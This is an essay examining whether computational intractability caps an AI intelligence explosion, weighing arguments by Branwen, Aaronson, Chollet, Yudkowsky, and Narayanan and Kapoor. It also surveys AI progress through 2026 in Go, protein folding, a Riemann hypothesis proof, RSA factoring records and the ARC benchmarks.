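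People can often change the problem, too. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car with poor vision can carry laser sensors. Branwen's most telling example is code-breaking, because cryptographers deliberately choose problems that are hard on typical inputs and not just in the worst case. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency mostly avoided the mathematical problems. It intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables, stole keys and put weaknesses into other people's software, and a theorem about factoring numbers doesn't protect against those methods.

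Some of the hard problems are part of AI research. Finding the best possible settings for a neural network is NP-hard, and so are several problems in chip layout. Engineers have trained networks and improved chips for decades without solving any of these problems exactly, so their hardness alone should not prevent an AI from improving AI.

### Speed, hardware and copies

Even on a problem that is hard for everyone, one agent can be much faster than another. Complexity theorists deliberately ignore constant factors, such as how good the code is or whether the chip suits the task. Together, these factors can change an agent's speed by several powers of ten. Branwen concludes that the best agent may solve problems two or ten times as large as its rivals can, which is more than "slightly" larger.

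This reply works well for problems where the work grows with the square of the number of items, but where each extra item doubles the work, a millionfold advantage in speed adds only 20 items. Adding hardware, or running a million copies of a program on different parts of the search, has the same effect as adding speed. The third step is therefore true for exact solutions to exponential problems, and Branwen's case has to rest on approximations and easy inputs.

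Copies matter more for tasks other than search. It takes millions of children and fifteen or more years of training to produce one world-class Go player, but anyone with a second computer can have a second AlphaZero. Branwen asks readers to imagine software minds no cleverer than people, running by the million on phones. They would face the same intractable problems as people do, but would still transform the economy. Step 7 fails here because many small contributions can add up to a large one.

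### When a small lead is worth a lot

The fourth step, that slightly better solutions earn slightly better rewards, is often false in competition. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second takes the prize, and a delivery company with a profit margin of one or two percent may double it by cutting its costs by the same percentage. Branwen makes a similar point about brains. A cat has about 760 million neurons, nearly eleven times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem eleven times as clever. Humans have 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron presumably contributed less than the one before, but humans have still remade the planet.

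The comparison is suggestive, but cats and people differ in more than neuron count. People also have language and culture, which let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned, so a cat with more neurons might have gained much less.

Felten described the opposite case in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. In a task such as recognising faces, every answer is either right or wrong, and a right answer has a fixed value. If people make 4 mistakes in 100 and an AI halves its error rate every year, the AI adds nothing until it catches up with people. It prevents 2 mistakes in 100 in the next year, 1 more the year after, and another half the year after that. Nearly all the benefit arrives soon after the AI overtakes people, and the total can never exceed 4 mistakes in 100. Felten granted that the benefit would be greater if a better answer made other tasks easier. One reader replied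 that if AI took the same sudden step in nearly every task, the result would be much like a singularity.

The fifth step does not account for how small advantages accumulate. Branwen's example is a match between Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was 2882, and the best program of 2016, rated 3358. By the Elo formula, the program should score about 94 percent. If that is its chance of winning each game, and there are no draws, Carlsen would win about one game in 17 but only one best-of-five match in 500. Much smaller advantages also accumulate, but more slowly. A player who wins 55 percent of games wins 59 percent of five-game matches and about 84 percent of 101-game matches.

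This kind of accumulation isn't the feedback Good had in mind, because the program is no stronger after the match than before it. The example shows that a modest gain in ability can have large effects in the world, but it doesn't show whether ability will compound.

### The same limits for people

Myhrvold had reassured human workers by pointing to the problems that computers will never solve. He wrote that people who push forward the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". He added that tasks such as running over rough terrain or reading body language were nearly impossible for machines of the foreseeable future.

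Branwen noticed that Myhrvold's own examples of successful AI, chess and Go, undercut his argument. Go on boards of any size is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Machines still became the best players because they only had to play better than people, not perfectly.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had a more general answer. Most experts expect that P doesn't equal NP, meaning that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems. In a passage that Branwen quotes, Aaronson says that this would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains just as much, so it doesn't distinguish people from machines. To defeat humanity, robots would need only imperfect heuristics that were better than ours, not a fast solution to every NP problem. A proof that P equals NP might bring such robots closer, but wouldn't guarantee them.

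In his blog post *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson answered a reader who asked how people manage to do mathematics at all if it is so hard computationally. He said that human mathematics is "an extremely hit-or-miss business". Mathematicians rely on heuristics from evolution and a few thousand years of mathematical ideas, and they don't usually care about arbitrary questions. A machine could learn the same heuristics or find better ones. A caution for optimists in the same discussion is that asking for the best possible solution often leads to the hard cases.

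### What is left of the argument

These replies refute the strong version of the argument, that theorems about hard problems keep machines close to the human level. The theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and none of them is about human ability. Where a ceiling does exist, there is no reason to expect it near the human level. Felten cites Regan's estimate that perfect chess would have a rating of around 3600, about 700 points above the peak of Carlsen, the strongest human player in history. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score less than 2 percent against perfect play.

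A weaker version of the argument, which needs no theorem, is that each improvement in AI may take so much more work than the last that better designers can't keep up, even with approximations and extra hardware. *Complexity no Bar to AI* doesn't rule this out. Branwen says only that anyone who wants to set such a limit has to trace, in detail, how efficiency turns into ability and ability into further resources. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord still allows for cases in which the gains from self-improvement quickly taper off.

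The outcome then depends on how steeply the difficulty of improving AI rises. In Naam's corrected model, an exponent of 1.1 allows machines 2,048 times as capable as the original team, while an exponent of 2 limits them to four times. Nobody can derive the exponent from complexity theory, because nobody has defined "designing a better mind" precisely enough to prove anything about it. Naam took his exponent from chemistry and Felten took his logarithm from chess, and neither had measured the difficulty of improving AI.

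## 2016 to 2026: how AI fared on problems that are hard in theory

Naam had used protein folding as an example of a hard problem, Myhrvold had pointed to mathematics, and Go had long been the standard example of a game too large for a computer to search. By the end of 2026, AI had made major progress on all three, yet no theorem about their difficulty had turned out to be wrong, because the theorems are about general problems and people mostly wanted answers to particular ones. In code-breaking, the particular problems are much closer to the general one, and they have mostly remained hard.

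### Go

Prominent computer scientists have often declared that "no machine will ever" do some particular thing. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives several examples, including a 1997 prediction about beating a 9-dan Go professional (the highest grade).

In 1983 John Robson proved that, under Japanese rules, the time needed to work out who is winning a Go position grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. The result seemed to support the pessimists, and it is stronger than NP-hardness because it would hold even if P equalled NP. But it describes only how the time grows as boards get larger, so it sets no limit for any single size, including the 19-by-19 grid that professionals always use.

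Exhaustive search is still hopeless in Go, whose 19-by-19 board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo avoided it by using two neural networks. One picked out promising moves, and the other estimated who was winning without playing the game to the end. A typical position offers around 250 legal moves, and considering only the ten most promising reduces a six-move search from about 244 trillion sequences to a million. DeepMind trained the networks on human games and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the strongest players in history, four games to one.

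Lighthill had complained that the best heuristics came from people. That was still partly true of AlphaGo but not of AlphaZero, which used no human games and played tens of millions against itself, as the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux recounts. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, and still beat the leading conventional program. Most of its computing power had gone into learning which positions were worth examining.

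None of these programs plays perfectly. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs, using a tactic researchers had found by training another program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo was far better than any human in the positions that normally arise, but an opponent who looked for positions it played badly could find them.

### Proteins

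A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The chain tends to settle into a shape with low energy. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model, where the chain has two kinds of unit and lies on a grid.

Real proteins seem unaffected by this. If each of 100 units could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, but many proteins in cells fold in less than a second. Folding can't involve a search through all the shapes, and it doesn't require a solution to the general problem. A chain that folded slowly or unpredictably would usually be useless to the organism, so evolution has mostly kept chains that fold well.

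DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used this history. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. To predict a new structure, it compares the protein with its relatives in other species. If two units far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. In a 2020 contest on structures that the organisers had not yet published, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100. Scientists consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

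AlphaFold 2 doesn't find the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and there is no reason to expect it to succeed on a chain constructed to encode a hard puzzle. Naam was right that the general problem is extremely hard and that exact physics calculations are out of reach, but he was wrong to treat this as a forecast for the proteins that biologists study. AlphaFold 2's success also depended on decades of laboratory work, which produced the data it was trained on.

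### Mathematical proofs

Theorem proving faces even stricter limits. Church and Turing showed that no program can settle every mathematical statement, however much computing power it has. According to Fox, the only two feats that will always be out of reach for machines are breaking the laws of physics and computing what no ordinary computer could ever compute. Restricting the search to short proofs helps only somewhat, because deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-complete.

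Checking a finished proof is easy compared with finding one, and AI systems can use this. Varoquaux describes a language model that proposes proof steps, which may be invalid, and a second program that filters out the invalid ones. This can allow the same rapid trial and error in mathematics that made AlphaZero possible in games.

By early 2026, language models were solving problems that had been open for decades. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve the 60-year-old Erdős Problem 1196. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the model supplied the main idea and leading mathematicians checked it.

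Much more famous problems followed in the autumn. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate can't be off by more than about 1.1 million at that point, and the limit is similarly tight everywhere else. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version, which experts had been able to work through.

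On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

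The AI had human help in finding the proof. Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People can't read the resulting proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, but people must still confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

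Undecidability and NP-completeness never ruled out this result, because they apply to methods that must handle every statement. The Riemann hypothesis is one statement, and it turned out to have a proof that a person and a machine could find. Nobody could have used complexity theory to predict the proof's length. Myhrvold's reassurance to people who work on the hardest problems looks much weaker now, but we can infer little from the proof about how many other open problems are within reach.

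### A proof that human-like AI is impossible to learn

Naam and Walsh had argued by analogy with hard problems. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive scientists and computer scientists tried to make a stronger case with a theorem about AI itself. They argued that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Dr. Ingenia can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program, no larger than some fixed size, that meets this condition:

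probability of a human-like response ≥ chance + a small margin

Chance here means the success rate of picking a behaviour at random. If people might respond to a situation with any of five behaviours out of a possible 1,000, chance is 0.5 percent. The program only has to beat this by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complicated, and Dr. Ingenia is allowed to fail most of the time.

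The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem already known to be hard:

1. The known problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, starts with a supply of examples. Each is a string of zeros and ones with a label, which is also 0 or 1.
2. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.
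3. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
4. They could run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, the labels would almost certainly be unpredictable.
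5. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's theorem rules out. So Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

(As usual in this field, "rules out" assumes that NP-hard problems really have no fast solution.)

Van Rooij and her co-authors wrote that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that its errors "cannot be contained to be small". They accepted that current systems can look impressively human, but predicted that rigorous tests would always expose the difference.

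The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the flaw in the third step. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), he points out that the strings and labels can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, while Dr. Ingenia's examples come from people. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and the photographs people look at contain edges, surfaces and objects. A method could use such structure and still fail completely on arbitrary strings. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

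To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. It would imply that even learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

To repair the proof, someone would first need to define human behaviour mathematically, and then show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. One idea is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from the results. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do such things with pen and paper. If the data include the intermediate steps, the rule may be easy to learn, and if someone deliberately hides them, the task is no longer natural. A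 repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into learning methods. The design of the 2012 network, for example, suited natural images especially well.

Guerzhoy claims only that the proof fails, not that human-like AI is learnable, and his reply is convincing on that point. Even if the theorem were sound, it would do little to help the limits camp, because it is about imitating people. DeepMind gave AlphaZero no human games to imitate, and it became stronger than AlphaGo, which had learned from them. Nor does a program need to respond like a person to find a step in a proof.

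### Codes

In Go, biology and mathematics, the cases people care about are easier than the worst ones, which helped AI systems. AI has no such advantage in breaking codes, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases too, and then pick cases at random.

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Most experts don't think it is NP-hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. People trust RSA because decades of attempts to find a fast method for ordinary computers have failed.

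The best known method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. Buhler, Lenstra and Pomerance, in *Factoring integers with the number field sieve*, derived its running time from assumptions that seem reasonable but that nobody has proved. Leaving out terms that matter less and less as numbers grow, the time to factor a number N is proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

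where ln is the natural logarithm. Cook (2025), in *Time needed to factor large integers*, notes that people often ignore the missing terms in practice. For a number of 829 bits (binary digits), ln N is about 575 and the whole exponent is 54.84. For 896 bits the exponent is 56.74. The difference is 1.90, and e to the power of 1.90 is about 6.7, so the larger number takes 6.7 times as much work. For 2,048 bits the exponent is 81.02, which means about 230 billion times as much work as for 829.

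| Length of the number | Work, with 829 bits as 1 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | factored in 2020 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 | factored on September 3, 2026 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 | factored on September 19, 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 | found in older systems |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion | minimum recommended length |

The 2020 record took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years, with the work spread over tens of thousands of machines (Schneier 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). It stood for more than six years, until Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic beat Lu's record. *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) says that he did it with Claude.

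Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. By the formula, the 2020 team's processors would have needed about 18,000 core-years to factor the same number, so each GPU did the work of roughly 600 of those cores. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break".

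Faster engineering is enough to threaten old 1,024-bit keys. Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, or roughly 900 GPU-years on Weis's figures, so a company with 10,000 suitable GPUs could finish in about a month. But a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one, or a trillion GPU-years, and ten million GPUs would need 100,000 years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers 2,048-bit keys out of reach for ordinary computers.

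These figures are rough. Cook estimates that a 2,048-bit number is roughly ten billion times as hard to factor as Lu's 862-bit number, while the formula without its smaller terms gives about 90 billion. On either estimate, returns to compute are poor. A thousandfold increase would extend the record only from 896 bits to about 1,170. If computers got a hundred times faster every decade, the rate Naam assumed, it would take more than fifty years for a 2,048-bit number to become as easy to factor as Weis's was.

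### Better algorithms

All these calculations assume that nobody finds a better method, which the history of factoring suggests is risky. The mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls that in 1970 people could barely factor a hard 20-digit number. By 1994 they had factored a 129-digit number that, according to an estimate published in *Scientific American* in the 1970s, would take 40 quadrillion years to factor.

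Faster computers helped, but they could not have done this alone. The most obvious method, dividing by every number up to the square root, takes up to ten billion divisions for a 20-digit number and more than 10⁶⁴ for a 129-digit one. Most of the progress came from methods such as Pomerance's quadratic sieve, which the number field sieve later overtook.

By late 2026, AI systems were also helping to develop methods. DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Longer keys remained secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

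On November 30, Anthropic published an unreleased Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions, and the security depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding points unusually close to a given one. Some general lattice problems are NP-hard, but practical systems use approximate versions on grids with extra symmetry, where the proofs of NP-hardness don't apply.

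Claude's main result was a quantum algorithm for certain problems of this symmetrical kind that runs in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial growth is faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much slower than exponential growth. A simple example is n raised to the power log₂ n. For a problem of size 1,000, that comes to about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. If a computer then becomes 1,000 times faster, the exponential method can handle a size of 1,010 and the quasi-polynomial one about 1,400. No increase in speed could turn the first kind of growth into the second. (The example shows the shape of the growth and not the cost of attacking any real system.)

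The practical consequences were limited. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm doesn't break the two main US standards based on lattices. It expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. The same model also produced evidence for the security of some lattice systems, in three of the four papers that Anthropic published.

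In a more worrying joint statement two days later, on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards were unaffected, but both now plan to adopt those standards sooner, in the first half of 2027. *The Record*, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit, the discovery doesn't break 2,048-bit RSA.

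Outsiders can't yet judge how large these weaknesses are. If they are serious, they show an important gap in the argument from intractability. The formula for the number field sieve describes the effect of more compute only for that method, so it doesn't limit an AI that finds new methods. Better methods may not exist, though. The number field sieve has been the leading method for about thirty years, and the AI-assisted records of September 2026 still relied on it.

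### Records and open questions

A search for unusual elliptic curves also combined speed with old ideas. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians want solutions that are whole numbers or fractions, and can combine known ones to produce more. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions that can each generate infinitely many others.

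The record rank for an elliptic curve rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32, Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A rise of three in about three months is remarkable after a rise of one in eighteen years, but mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, which is what they most want to know. The new record shows only that any limit is at least 32.

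P versus NP was also still unsolved in late November 2026, according to a Yam News survey of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Eisele mentions one AI result in the area, a proof by a research version of Claude that VP, an algebraic counterpart of P, differs from another class of problems. The proof shows that some problems are hard rather than making them easier to solve.

Most experts expect that P differs from NP, and a proof of this would not change how useful AlphaFold's predictions and the Riemann proof are. A proof that P equals NP could matter far more, but only if it came with a method that was fast in practice. Such a method would factor any RSA key in use today and find short proofs wherever they exist. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would satisfy the definition of P, but even for a problem of size 10 it would need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

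## 2017 to 2026: limits set by the world and by the field of work

A factoring problem or a Go position contains everything needed to solve it, but most work requires outside information. A doctor needs test results, a weather forecaster needs measurements, and a manager needs to know things that nobody has written down. Some critics of the intelligence explosion therefore rely less on computational difficulty than on the idea that ability depends on a field of work and its surroundings. In their view, intelligence is not a single quantity that more compute can raise.

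### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that scientific progress is roughly linear, although the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially. He judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

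To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with the same total effort to spend, and took the most valuable discoveries they still had enough effort to make. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

He then imagined an AI that does AI research and gets faster with each discovery, while the discoveries become less valuable. As in the objection to Good's argument, the shrinking gains add up to a limited total. The AI's speed therefore levels off, and progress falls toward zero unless someone supplies exponentially growing resources.

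The AI in Chollet's model stagnates because he assumed a finite stock of discoveries. He acknowledged that with an infinite stock, progress would be proportional to effort. His simulated values also fall by 61 percent and then 21 percent, although his model of the AI assumes a steady rate of decline. He had no data, and told readers to treat the model as something they had read "on a random blog".

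Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* argued more broadly that intelligence is always fitted to a situation. An octopus's brain is specialised in being an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Surroundings matter even for people with identical brains, since a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. If brainpower were the main constraint, Chollet argued, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, but they don't. He expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI eventually, but thought no single AI could then build a better one. Civilisation already improves itself by using tools to make better tools, and he believed bottlenecks had kept even this progress roughly linear.

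He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems. For example, if all eight sequences of three coin tosses are equally likely, two heads are followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another, so every rule for predicting the third toss is right half the time.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the AI research institute he co-founded. He pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past has no connection with the future. In our world the two are connected, and some methods can use that connection in many more situations than others.

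His example was a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the chance that the next toss is heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about 67 percent. It can learn the bias of any coin, which makes it more general than a rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 percent. If the coin is fair, this more general rule loses very little. But it cannot detect a strict alternation between heads and tails, which a person would notice, so people are more general still. The theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than people. Aaronson more bluntly called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it a bad sign.

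Yudkowsky thought that we can learn little about the limits of intelligence from geniuses, because human brains are so similar. People have walked on the Moon, but even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything that human players had learned about the game. He accepted that an AI would need some experience of the world, but not that it would necessarily need a lot. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, waiting for experiments might reduce the gain to fiftyfold, which would still be enormous.

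Yudkowsky was less convincing in disputing Chollet's claim that progress is linear. He cited the exponential growth of the world economy, but Chollet was writing mainly about scientific understanding, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had not sped up recently, which he blamed on bureaucracy. Chollet's claim is no better supported, because it relies on his impression of how important the discoveries were.

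The Go example is also hard to generalize. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, but nobody can simulate a patient or a company that well.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from that experience. He argued that skill alone, such as skill at Go, is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" it with enough data or built-in knowledge. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

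He compared general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so it makes sense to call someone fit, but nobody is fit enough to survive on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are very good at finding a short round trip through a few points on a map, probably because they evolved to navigate. When researchers asked for the longest trip instead, people did worse than one of the simplest computer methods, which always goes to the farthest remaining point.

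This definition allows for superhuman AI. Chollet wrote that there is no reason to assume people learn as efficiently as possible, and that machines might learn more efficiently or across a wider range of tasks.

### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that scores rose slowly. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the puzzles with a brute-force search, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5 percent. Making language models larger barely raised scores until developers had the models reason at length before answering.

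ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each. OpenAI's o3 solved at most 2 or 3 percent of them that spring. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6 percent by December 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent.

Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. The test's files represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly used 3 for green and 6 for magenta without being given the code. The foundation concluded that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles for training, which weakens the claim that each test puzzle is new to the model.

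The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI systems could explore. It consists of small video games without instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

score = (moves by a typical successful person / moves by the AI)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25 percent, and one that needs five times as many gets 4 percent. An AI that plays slightly faster than the person earns a small bonus. All the leading models scored 0.5 percent or less at launch. People could solve every game, in the sense that at least two of the ten who tried each one finished it.

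The foundation wrote at the time that highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations was "still well outside our reach". AI systems closed that gap on the foundation's own test within six months. The best score was 7.8 percent in early July, 30 percent in late July and 99.95 percent in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent in November.

The later scores depend partly on how much a model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, with one that preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent on its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7 percent on its highest. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7 percent on every setting, so on this test preserving the reasoning raised the low-setting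 score more than switching to the highest setting did.

In the second setup, GPT-6 Astra on its highest setting needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels. But its best run cost about 19,000 dollars for 55 games, or around 340 dollars a game, while the people who took the test cost about 13 dollars a game before bonuses.

By Chollet's own standard, these results are strong evidence against the idea that machines can only repeat skills they learned in training, but they don't show that AI can adapt to every situation. ARC Prize doesn't describe GPT-6 Astra as generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

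### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on that wider world. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything without becoming a separate, superintelligent species. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products people make with it, and both from its spread through society. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, language models are an invention and AI code editors are a product. Individuals then start making simple apps, and much later people may adapt to a world of highly personalised software.

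Narayanan and Kapoor expect this spread to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They had studied about 50 systems that predict individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

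Experience can also be slow to collect. AlphaZero learned its games in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road to learn from their crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials and economic policies.

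Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but in one study 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group attributes the delay in self-driving cars to how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which it says could improve.

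The group is right that human learning speed isn't a natural limit, but a teenager starting driving lessons has already spent more than fifteen years watching the world move. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI without changing how the hospital runs. The reply is most persuasive about AI companies, which can use a new model immediately, without a regulator's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the effects come from deployment. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, although they separately doubt that one will happen.

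Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Chollet, deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and they think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. AI Futures Project answers with a parody from 2017 that uses similar reasoning to conclude that no machine can be larger than a person. "Larger" might refer to height, weight or volume, and a long, thin snake is hard to rank, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. The parody shows that a vague scale can still be used to compare things that are very far apart, but not that AI will be far ahead of people in every field.

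### Three reasons for a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people are already close to the best possible performance in many important tasks, though they accept that machines can far outperform people at chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

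An AI system can stop improving at a task for three different reasons:

- No better answer exists. Once a program plays Hex perfectly, extra compute can't improve its results.
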